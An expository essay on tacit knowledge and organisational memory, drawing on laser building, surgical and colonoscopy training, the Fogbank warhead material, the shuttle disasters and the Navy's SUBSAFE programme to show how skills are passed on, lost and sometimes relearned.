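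*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. Interviewers then took them through particular cases and drew out a list of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a course for newcomers.

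### Lasers and nuclear weapons

The classic study of tacit knowledge in science is about the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. It was not especially difficult to build. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later interviewed people at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or hired someone who had worked at one. Even then, the first attempt often failed, because the people who had built working lasers did not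 fully understand them. A scientist at a Canadian laboratory realised only from past experience that another group's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people had thought unimportant.

The study shows that the published papers were not enough to build the device, but partly because scientists left things out on purpose. One told Collins that an article always proves you have built the device, but gives "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists also answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything more. Some of the successful contact was by telephone, which carries only words, so people could have written down at least part of what they passed on.

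A much fuller article appeared later, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Collins knew of only one laboratory that was following it, and its staff began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a Russian measurement of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, which Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat. They succeeded only after physicists from Glasgow and Moscow had spent time in each other's laboratories, according to Cardiff University. Collins thinks a lack of tacit knowledge was only part of the problem, because the physicists also had to trust one another. He suggests that scientists report how many attempts an experiment took, so that others know how hard it is.

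In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) draw on the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that designing nuclear weapons takes judgement, which designers pass on to one another in person. If all design work stopped and the designers died without training successors, they argue, that judgement would be lost even though the documents would survive. Anyone who started again would have to reinvent part of it, so in a limited sense the weapons would have been "uninvented".

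The early history gives them some support. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

An experiment at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, is evidence to the contrary. In the mid-1960s the laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience and no access to secrets to design a bomb, and its specialists judged that the design would probably have worked. But the physicists never had to build anything, and when they proposed a test, experienced designers worked out the result for them.

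Weapons designers also have an interest in seeming irreplaceable. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, asks how essential tacit knowledge is when a country needs fissile material, money and institutions that can run an enormous project. A programme could be slow because it lacks any one of these. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is more convincing as a warning that skills can disappear than as an estimate of how long relearning them would take.

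### How an apprenticeship works

The most influential account of apprenticeship is *Situated Learning* (1991), by the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger. They argue that newcomers learn by doing real but minor parts of the work, then gradually taking on more important ones. Apprentice tailors in Liberia, for example, began with hems and buttons, where mistakes are easy to undo. They learned to cut out garments last, even though cutting is the first step in making one, because a bad cut wastes the cloth.

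Lave and Wenger also describe an apprenticeship that worked badly. Trainee butchers in some American supermarkets did real work, but they spent their days wrapping meat in a separate room, where they could not watch the experienced butchers do the cutting they were supposed to learn.

Surgical residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, shows each part of the process. A new resident watches operations and helps position the patient. Later the resident makes the first incision, holds tissue out of the way and closes the wound, while the senior surgeon does the difficult part in between. Open surgery often takes four hands, so the surgeon needs the resident's help, and both look at the same few centimetres of tissue. If the resident pulls too hard, the surgeon can point it out within seconds, while the resident still remembers how the tissue felt.

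A surgeon training a resident gives up control in stages. At first the surgeon operates and explains, then talks the resident through each move. Later the resident leads while the surgeon assists, and finally the resident operates and the surgeon steps in only to protect the patient. Surgeons sum up this process as "see one, do one, teach one". American residents in general surgery must log at least 850 operations, including 100 basic and 75 complex operations done through small incisions with a camera.

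Learning beside an expert is expensive because an expert can supervise only one or two people at a time, but high-risk industries still depend on it. In *An Integrated Model for the Institutionalisation of Tacit Knowledge in Safety-Critical Environments*, Maungwa, Mabaso and colleagues reviewed research and official documents on aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. They found that formal systems mainly store procedures, while people still learn judgement through mentoring and shared work.

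### Recognising a situation

Klein's research on fire commanders is the best-known account of what experts gain from this practice. In the 1980s, he and two colleagues studied how commanders make good decisions when they have no time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to weigh two.

When a fire commander recognises a familiar type of fire, a plausible action comes to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out in that building and gives the order if it would work. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to adjust it, and moves on to the next most plausible action only if no adjustment works. Kahneman and Klein report that researchers have found the same method among military commanders and managers of offshore oil platforms.

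Experts can also recognise when a situation doesn't fit what they expect. In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant and his crew sprayed water on what looked like a simple kitchen fire, but the water had little effect. The room was also too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and moments later the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement below them.

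These accounts come from interviews after the event, so commanders may have remembered their decisions as more orderly than they were. The interviews may also underrepresent mistaken hunches, because a lieutenant who had the same feeling and was wrong would have had a much less memorable story to tell.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman had the opposite experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

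Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, but in their joint paper they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable signs of what is happening or will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those signs. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound.

| Person and task | Are there reliable signs? | Is there enough practice and feedback? | How far to trust their intuition |
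|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, during a common operation | Yes, in the anatomy and how tissue responds | Yes, often within seconds | A long way |
| Surgeon, predicting a patient's health in five years | Some | Little, because results come late and have many causes | With caution |
| Reactor operator, in normal running | Yes | Yes, every shift | A long way |
| Reactor operator, in a rare emergency | Yes, because the physics is regular | Only in training | Only as far as the training was realistic |
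| Forecaster of rare disasters | Few, and conditions keep changing | Almost none | Very little |

The crew at Three Mile Island had reliable signs of a leak in the pressure and water level readings, but no practice at reading them together. Relying on the water level alone had worked in normal operation. An intuition of this kind probably feels the same whether it is right or wrong.

A forecaster of rare disasters gets too little feedback to discover a mistake. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a certain disaster at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 0.1 percent. If the first is right, the chance of a 30-year career without the disaster is 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent. If the second is right, it is 97 percent. A career without the disaster is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the second estimate as under the first, although the estimates differ tenfold.

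Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease.

The two conditions are easier to apply to a particular judgement than to a person. Kahneman and Klein note that auditors may be good at checking accounts but poor at noticing fraud, and that weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. It can also be hard to know in advance whether reliable signs exist. The political scientist Philip Tetlock took years to find that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, which was not obvious when he started.

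### How much practice it takes

Surgeons seem to do much of their learning on patients after their apprenticeship has ended. A 2007 study by the statistician Andrew Vickers and colleagues covered 72 surgeons and 7,765 men whose prostates they had removed because of cancer. The estimated chance that the cancer would return within five years was 17.9 percent if the surgeon had done 10 such operations before, and 10.7 percent if the surgeon had done 250. The improvement levelled off only at around 250 operations. Some of the difference may have arisen because weaker surgeons gave up the operation early.

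Researchers have also studied how long it takes to learn colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of trainees who found more precancerous growths once they had done about 140 supervised examinations. They needed about 325 examinations of men or 539 of women to reach an adequate detection rate. In another study, trainees' detection rates did not change after their first 300 examinations. These figures are averages for one task and one measure, so they are a poor test of whether a particular trainee is ready.

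### When robots took over the second pair of hands

Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, spent two years comparing how residents learned open and robotic surgery. He watched 94 operations, totalling 478 hours, at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more. His paper, *Shadow Learning* (2018), concludes that the usual apprenticeship worked well in open surgery but broke down in robotic surgery.

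In robotic surgery, one surgeon controls all the instruments from a console. Beane (2018), in *Young surgeons are learning robotic surgery in the shadows*, explains that surgeons therefore no longer needed a resident's hands. When surgeons did give residents a turn, they tended to hover and constantly correct them. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" than in open surgery. Like the supermarket butchers' trainees, residents were close to the work but did little of it.

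A minority became competent anyway, in ways their hospitals did not officially approve. Some neglected the rest of their training to concentrate on robots. Others practised on simulators in the evenings or studied recordings, and one watched the same hour-long video about 200 times. Some found surgeons too busy to supervise them, and then operated at the edge of their own ability, often against hospital policy.

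All three methods had drawbacks. In *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (IEEE Spectrum, 2022), Beane points out that public videos usually show operations in which nothing went wrong, so viewers don't learn how to recover from a mistake. Residents who specialise too early may also be unprepared when a robotic operation goes badly and they have to open the patient up by hand.

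Beane's study cannot show whether patients were harmed. Recent surveys suggest that trainees still get too little practice. In *Robotic thoracic surgery training in the UK and Republic of Ireland*, a 2026 survey of 82 trainees, the typical respondent had assisted at 20 robotic operations but had not performed a full one. Trainees may underestimate how much they do, though. *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024) found that residents at one American programme spent more time at the controls than they thought.

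Hospitals can partly fix this by changing who assists beside the patient. *Bedside assistant models in robotic abdominal and pelvic surgery*, a 2026 review, describes a transplant programme that brought in a dedicated team for that role. Trainee surgeons then acted as the main surgeon in 94.2 percent of the operations they attended, up from 18.9 percent. This is a before-and-after comparison at one programme, and being listed as the main surgeon may not mean doing most of the operation. Still, the increase suggests that the robot was not the only thing keeping trainees from operating.

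### Colonoscopy after doctors got used to AI

Experts can also lose a skill if a tool does part of the work for them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The clinics used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without it in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

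The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one precancerous growth or cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and paid less attention without it.

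But nobody assigned doctors to the two periods at random, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose skill in three months, rather than change their habits.

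The results with the software on also make lost skill a less certain explanation. Earlier trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. In Poland, doctors using it found growths in 25.3 percent of examinations, no better than before it arrived. Busier clinics or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but did not know why more than a third of patients were examined.

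Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used similar software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. This may mean that any harm is temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days. But the Norwegian trial is too small to rule out lasting harm, because its margin of error includes a true fall to about 23 percent.

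The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had the software and 39.5 percent while they used it. They did no better after it was removed than at the start, allowing for differences between patients, so the software did not clearly teach them to find more polyps on their own. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report more lasting benefits for doctors who trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors and used existing records.

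### How apprenticeship passes on bad habits

An apprentice copies what the expert does, with little basis for deciding which parts matter. In Collins's laser study, one laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the electrodes had to be made very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the mistaken belief wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

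A bad habit can survive much longer in work where failures are rare. If a ward's nurses sign for second checks they haven't made, a new nurse learns to do the same, and most shifts still end without harm. A junior doctor who trained under the typhoid specialist would have learned to feel patients' tongues, and the patients who fell ill would have seemed to confirm the method.

The best evidence that training has lasting effects comes from childbirth. In a 2009 study, David Asch and colleagues compared 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York by where the obstetricians had trained. Doctors from the worst fifth of training programmes had major complications in 13.6 percent of deliveries, compared with 10.3 percent for doctors from the best fifth. Stronger programmes may attract more able residents, but the gap changed little after allowing for doctors' licensing examination scores.

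Learning from several experts gives an apprentice some protection against any one expert's mistakes. A resident who moves between hospitals will see surgeons do the same operation in different ways, and can ask whether the differences matter. The hospitals can help by recording patients' outcomes, because an expert's impression of the results may be as unreliable as Kahneman's impressions of his officer candidates.

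## How organisations remember and forget

Apprenticeship preserves an expert's judgement only while someone keeps training newcomers. Organisational forgetting is the loss of working knowledge through disuse, staff turnover or reorganisation. *Organizational forgetting Part I* (2020), a review of the research, points out that some forgetting is deliberate and useful. The operators of Babcock & Wilcox reactors, for example, needed to unlearn the habit of trusting the water level alone.

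### Where organisations keep what they know

Organisations hold their memory in several places, and each can fail in a different way. In 1991 the management researchers James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson described five inside the organisation: individuals, culture, routines, the structure of roles, and the physical workplace. They treated outside archives separately. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* adds electronic stores of information.

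| Store | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People | An engineer who remembers an old fault | The engineer leaves, or nobody knows to ask |
| Culture | Reactor operators' belief that the pumps must never fill the system | People apply the belief where it is wrong |
| Routines | A refinery's start-up procedure | People skip steps, or change the equipment without changing the procedure |
| Structure | A post whose holder must read reports from other plants | A reorganisation abolishes the post |
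| Equipment and workplace | A drug pump that nobody can set to a dangerous rate | A buyer who doesn't know why the limit matters chooses a cheaper pump |
| Documents and databases | An accident report | Nobody can find it, or its writers left out the reasons |

Most lessons start in someone's head or in a document. Before the Three Mile Island accident, some people knew the lesson of Davis-Besse and it had been written down, but it had not reached operators' routines. People are an unreliable store of knowledge even before they leave. In *Safeguards Knowledge Management & Retention at U.S. National Laboratories*, Haddal, Jones and colleagues studied specialists who help check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. In laboratories with no system for passing on their knowledge, newcomers may learn something critical only if they know whom to ask and what to ask about.

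### A model of learning and forgetting

Researchers usually measure forgetting through production costs, because factories record them every month. The standard model treats knowledge as a stock that grows with output and shrinks with time:

K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t)

where K(t) is the knowledge an organisation has in month t, q(t) is the number of units it makes that month, and λ is the share of the previous month's knowledge that survives. If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing. The cost of each unit, c, falls as a power of knowledge:

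c(t) = aK(t)^(−b)

where a and b are constants. On an "80 percent learning curve", doubling the stock of knowledge reduces the unit cost to 80 percent of what it was. That means 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32.

If a factory on this curve makes nothing for a year, its knowledge shrinks to λ¹² of the original, and its unit cost when work resumes is λ^(−12b) times what it was before the stoppage.

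| Knowledge kept each month (λ) | Knowledge left after a year | Rise in unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 89% | 4% |
| 0.97 | 69% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 54% | 22% |
| 0.85 | 14% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 204% |

A factory can forget even while it keeps producing. If it makes q units every month, its knowledge eventually settles at q/(1 − λ), the level at which each month's learning replaces what the factory forgets. That level equals 20 months' output at λ = 0.95, but only four months' at λ = 0.75. If the factory permanently halves its output, it will eventually lose half its knowledge, and on this curve its unit cost will rise by 25 percent.

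### How fast shipyards and aircraft makers forgot

The best-known estimate of how quickly organisations forget comes from the American shipyards that mass-produced Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that the yards kept about 75 percent of their knowledge from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped production for a year would have lost almost all its knowledge.

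Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used the original records in the National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building. These changes matter because a yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship needs more labour even if it has forgotten nothing. He found much slower forgetting, at a rate that "may well be zero".

Later writers have been less cautious. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, kingcnut repeats a claim that Thompson found a loss of 3 to 6 percent a month, enough to destroy half of a yard's knowledge in about a year. Under the model, 69 percent would remain after a year at the lower rate and 48 percent at the higher, so a yard would lose half only at a rate near 6 percent.

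Aircraft usually become cheaper to build as the manufacturer gains experience, but Lockheed's L-1011 airliner needed more labour after the company cut production. In a study published in 2000, Lanier Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept about 61 percent of its experience from one year to the next, or 96 percent a month.

Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes how Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski challenged this explanation. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker, and knew other reasons why costs rise. Suppliers run short of parts, workers go on strike, and airlines with grounded aircraft ask for parts from unfinished ones. When the three economists included these problems in their model, it closely matched McDonnell Douglas's costs without assuming any forgetting. Their explanation of the L-1011 is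 less certain because they had no direct data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure.

They also looked at strikes, when supervisors took over the production line. Costs rose only slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. For a strike that stopped all work for three months, the model predicts a rise of about 5 percent at λ = 0.95 and 32 percent at λ = 0.75. The small rise is therefore good evidence against very fast forgetting, but it is consistent with slow forgetting. The supervisors' work on the line may also have preserved knowledge that would have been lost in a complete shutdown.

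The rate of forgetting probably varies. Madsen and Desai estimated that lessons from rocket failures fade by 11 percent a year, or only about 1 percent a month, while the safety benefit of a fatal coal mine accident had vanished after about five years. In the production model, people are also assumed to practise everything they know whenever they make another unit, which isn't true of high-risk work. Operators can run a reactor every day for ten years and still forget how to handle an emergency that never happens.

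### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, an American nuclear warhead that submarines carry. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's warheads, decided in 2000 to start making Fogbank again, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The agency then found it no longer knew how. Fox News quotes a government finding that the agency had kept few records when it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost everyone with the expertise had since retired or left.

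The agency recognised the danger and planned for it sensibly. As GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, explains, it intended to build a new plant early, practise in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. It carried out each part late or incompletely:

- The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at its site in 30 years, and the builders underestimated how long it would take to train staff and prepare the equipment.
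- Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 because the agency spent the money on other warheads. It resumed the following year, but the agency never did as much as it had planned.
- The agency dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests, and partly because the agency had made Fogbank before and felt sure it could do so again.

In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. The delay cost $69 million, including $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby and its technicians in practice.

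The agency already had a written lesson about this mistake. In its review of the refurbishment of another warhead, the W87, it had warned staff not to assume it could make something just because it had done so before. GAO also blames the agency's management more than its lost knowledge, noting that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. In a reply published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency said that its difficulties were normal for restarting a complex process, but that retirements had made them worse. The two explanations are compatible, because relearning the process was always going to be slow and the agency left itself too little time to do it.

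Better records might not have been enough. Historic Mysteries explains that Fogbank depended on an impurity from one of its ingredients. Modern cleaning methods removed the substance responsible, and the original makers had never known that it mattered. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* also identifies the impurity as the solution, citing an article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Interviews with the retired makers could not have revealed the impurity's role. A full record of the ingredients and each cleaning step would still have helped, because engineers could have compared the old process with the new one.

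Fogbank gives some support to MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that the skills behind nuclear weapons can disappear while the documents survive. But the agency recovered the skill of making Fogbank in about eight years, and afterwards understood it better than the original makers had. Nuclear Watch New Mexico adds that supporters of new warheads used the loss of Fogbank to argue that refurbishing old warheads would not work, which gave them a reason to make the loss sound permanent.

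### Challenger and Columbia

Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's engineers knew about the damaged booster seals but had become used to them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts something its own standards once ruled out.

The design allowed for no hot-gas damage to the seals. When engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, they studied it and concluded that the seals still had a wide margin of safety. They found more damage after later flights, and each time they compared it with what they had already accepted. They had first expected no damage, then accepted damage within the range they had seen, and finally accepted the failure of the first seal in a joint as long as the second one held.

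Vaughan found that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and had recorded and reviewed each decision, although many people believed that managers had broken the rules to keep to the launch schedule. This makes the problem harder to catch, because an audit would have found the paperwork in order. Her explanation works better for the years before the accident than for the night before the launch. That night, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against launching in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them after NASA objected.

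NASA redesigned the seals, and no other shuttle was lost to a seal failure. Foam from the fuel tank had also been hitting shuttles since the first flight, although the original requirements prohibited it. As one shuttle after another landed safely, managers began to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. When foam hit Columbia's wing in January 2003, engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request.

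The Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted a chapter of its 2003 report to the parallels with Challenger and concluded that "the causes of the institutional failure responsible for Challenger have not been fixed". NASA had set up a safety office at its headquarters after 1986, for example, but the office had no direct authority over the shuttle programme. The technical lesson of Challenger lasted because NASA had built it into the boosters, while the organisational lesson depended on people continuing to question damage that had so far been harmless.

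Turnover probably made this harder. Goodman (2005), in *Knowledge Capture and Management for Space Flight Systems*, notes that both shuttle accident investigations partly blamed a poor understanding of how the shuttle's systems had performed. Mercury, NASA's first crewed spacecraft, made its last flight just over four years after the agency awarded the contract, so mostly the same people could design and fly it. The shuttle's last flight came 39 years after its contract, and by 2005 some of the engineers joining the programme had been born after the first launch.

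Several thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed on an uncrewed flight in 2022, and thrusters failed again in June 2024 as the capsule approached the International Space Station with two astronauts on board. NASA brought the capsule back empty. In February 2026, NASA investigators reported that hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and cultural problems had all contributed. NASA and Boeing remembered the earlier failures but flew a crew before anyone had fully explained them, much as NASA had done with the seals and the foam.

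### Lessons at a space research centre

For *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people in the flight software department of a national space research centre, which supports about 15 missions. None described a regular process for collecting lessons, though the interviewers had expected engineers who write spacecraft software to be good at preserving them. Half said that nobody wrote lessons down, and all ten had seen the same kinds of failure recur.

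The department relied mostly on the memory of one senior engineer, whom colleagues asked for help when they were stuck. A project manager once called this engineer in distress because a satellite would not start. The engineer recognised the fault as one that someone had fixed three months earlier. The same engineer described questionnaires for reviewing failures and applying the lessons to new designs, but none of the other nine mentioned them.

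Records were spread across a wiki, a bug tracker, meeting notes and chat channels. One engineer complained of not knowing where to search. Another said it was usually impossible to find a page unless someone sent the link. Official guidelines required teams to record lessons, but nobody enforced this. The department's software rules filled a document of 150 to 200 pages, which people rarely opened.

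Most of the engineers blamed staff turnover for some of the loss. One had joined the centre to work under a senior colleague who then left, and "so much knowledge was just gone within seconds". All said they lacked time, because they were also researchers and sometimes project managers. Several admitted this was a poor excuse, since fixing the same fault repeatedly takes time too. Others thought good coding standards and tests already prevented most failures, so they saw no need for a separate process to learn from failures.

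In one case a lesson did last. After a fault came back, a team wrote a short guide on what to do and what to avoid. Newcomers followed it, and the fault did not return. Hardware teams at the centre also kept a collection of typical faults. The software engineers attributed this to the higher cost of hardware mistakes. One engineer disagreed that software was easy to fix, because approval to update software on the space station can take up to a year.

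The study is small, and two of its ten interviewees are co-authors, although they did not help analyse the interviews. Five more interviews at four organisations, in defence, health care, manufacturing and the car industry, gave similar results. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues did not count failures, so they can't show how many a better system would have prevented. They suggest that language models could help engineers find old lessons, but warn that people who ignore a wiki may also ignore a new tool.

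### Why people don't read lessons databases

NASA has had a lessons database since the 1990s, and its rules require project managers to use it. In 2012 the agency's inspector general found that managers rarely consulted it or added to it.

Organisations lose knowledge partly because engineers don't always write down their reasoning. Goodman, who worked for the company that operated the shuttle, explains that a software project normally has to deliver the final equations but not the reasoning that produced them. Engineers may document that reasoning early in a programme, while the technology is new, but lose interest once the system works. Company secrecy and export laws can also keep documents from people who need them later. Goodman observes that an organisation can lose enough knowledge in little more than a year to make recent work hard to follow.

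Better search would solve only some of this. Engineers search for a lesson after they suspect a problem, but the most valuable lessons are about dangers that nobody suspects. Nobody at Three Mile Island would have looked up "water level rises while pressure falls" without already having reason to doubt the water level reading. Engineers can't realistically read every lesson in advance either. At five minutes each, 2,000 lessons would take about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, and most would be irrelevant to the reader's job.

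A database also makes it easy to treat a lesson as learned once someone has filed it. An entry that no one has to read does less to prevent another failure than one line in a checklist that the crew must complete before starting the pumps.

### SUBSAFE and what keeps a lesson in use

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is one of the most successful attempts to keep a lesson from being forgotten. On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people on board. Navy investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, which shut down the reactor, and that ice had then blocked the air lines the crew needed to surface. Some later analysts think an electrical failure came first. Either way, the Navy had reason to worry about the pipes, because before the dive a shipyard had tested a sample of Thresher's joints, found about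 14 percent of them below standard, and left most of the others untested.

The Navy set up SUBSAFE before the end of that year. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or help it to recover from flooding. The people working on each part must produce evidence that someone else can check, such as a test result or a measurement. An experienced engineer's assurance is not enough. Auditors who don't answer to the programme's managers inspect the submarines and the shipyards. A submarine without a valid certificate may not dive to its full depth.

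Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not been through full SUBSAFE certification. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 20. Better designs and navigation must explain some of the improvement, so we cannot tell from the record how much SUBSAFE contributed. The programme also depends on honest evidence. For about three decades, until 2017, a metallurgist at one of the Navy's suppliers falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarines, and the audits did not catch it.

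SUBSAFE gives people the reasons for its rules, which helps them follow a rule when it seems like a waste of time and notice when it doesn't apply. Reactor operators, for example, had a rule against letting the emergency pumps fill the system, because the pressure could rise dangerously without a cushion of steam. An operator who remembered that reason could have asked why the rule mattered when the pressure was falling. A written reason also helps protect a rule from a later manager who sees only the time and money it takes.

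The programme also retells the story of Thresher in training every year, so that people born long after 1963 know what the paperwork is for. Repeating it on a fixed date means nobody has to notice a danger first. The retelling can become an empty ceremony, though, and is probably most useful when people also practise something, as reactor crews do in simulators.

Finally, a specific person or office has to be responsible for the lesson after the people who learned it have left. In SUBSAFE, that responsibility belongs to a permanent office, which can withhold a certificate. At the space research centre, it fell to one engineer, who thought people should always use the questionnaires but admitted that nobody could require it.

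## Whether training and tools can speed up the learning

A permanent office can keep a lesson in use, but newcomers still need years beside an expert to develop judgement. Attempts to speed this up rest on three claims: that training can compress years of practice into weeks, that a tool can supply an expert's judgement when someone needs it, whether or not that person ever learns it, and that a tool can help an organisation find the lessons in its own records. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a checklist can prevent a mistake without making anyone more skilled, and a skilled operator may still never hear about an incident at another plant.

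### Sherlock and the rare fault

In ordinary work, learners rarely meet hard problems, and they meet them in no useful order. In the 1980s, US Air Force technicians who repaired electronics from F-15 fighters used a large test station, which sent signals to a suspect unit and measured its response. Sometimes the station itself broke, and technicians had to find the fault in a machine whose workings they mostly couldn't see. Gott (1995) explains in *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs* that these breakdowns were too rare to give trainees much practice. Parker writes in *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* that the most experienced people usually handled them, because the workshop's priority was to keep aircraft flying.

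The Air Force and the University of Pittsburgh built a computer tutor called Sherlock, which presented 34 faults in a planned sequence. Trainees decided what to measure and which parts to replace. As in the real workshop, the repair manual's suggested fix rarely worked. A trainee who got stuck could ask for hints at five levels, from a summary of the steps so far to exact instructions for the next one. A second version also replayed the trainee's solution next to an expert's and asked the trainee to criticise their own. Trainees therefore worked through many rare, hard cases in quick succession and received an expert's comments while they still remembered their reasoning.

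For the first trial, researchers paired 32 technicians by skill and randomly chose one of each pair to use Sherlock. Those technicians spent an average of 20 hours on it over about three weeks, while the others continued training on the job. On a test in which technicians talked through how they would find a fault, the Sherlock group scored about 20 points higher. Its members averaged 28 months' experience, but their average score was close to that of technicians with 114 months. Five to six months later, the group still led by about 15 points.

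Gott reports a second trial at three air bases, which also tested technicians on equipment they had never seen.

| Group | Average experience | Score on the test station | Score on unfamiliar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the job only | About 33 months | 58 to 59 | 55 |
| Sherlock | About 33 months | 91 to 95 | 82 |
| Master technicians | 124 months | 85 to 86 | 91 |

The Sherlock group kept most of its lead over the other trainees when the equipment changed, so its members had learned more than a list of faults. But they beat the master technicians only on the equipment that Sherlock covered. The masters seem to have learned something from ten years of varied work that Sherlock did not teach.

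The tests also asked technicians to describe repairs instead of making them. The Sherlock group did better on every principle of good fault-finding that Gott measured, except that it did not take significantly fewer unsafe actions. Unsafe actions matter most in high-risk work, though they may have been too rare in both groups to show a difference.

### The Navy's Digital Tutor

A more ambitious project, the Digital Tutor, trained new Navy recruits as computer network technicians in 16 weeks. It came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The developers looked for people who were expert both in a subject and in teaching it one to one, and designed software to imitate those people's teaching. Students learned a concept, then used it to solve problems on the systems that Navy ships use.

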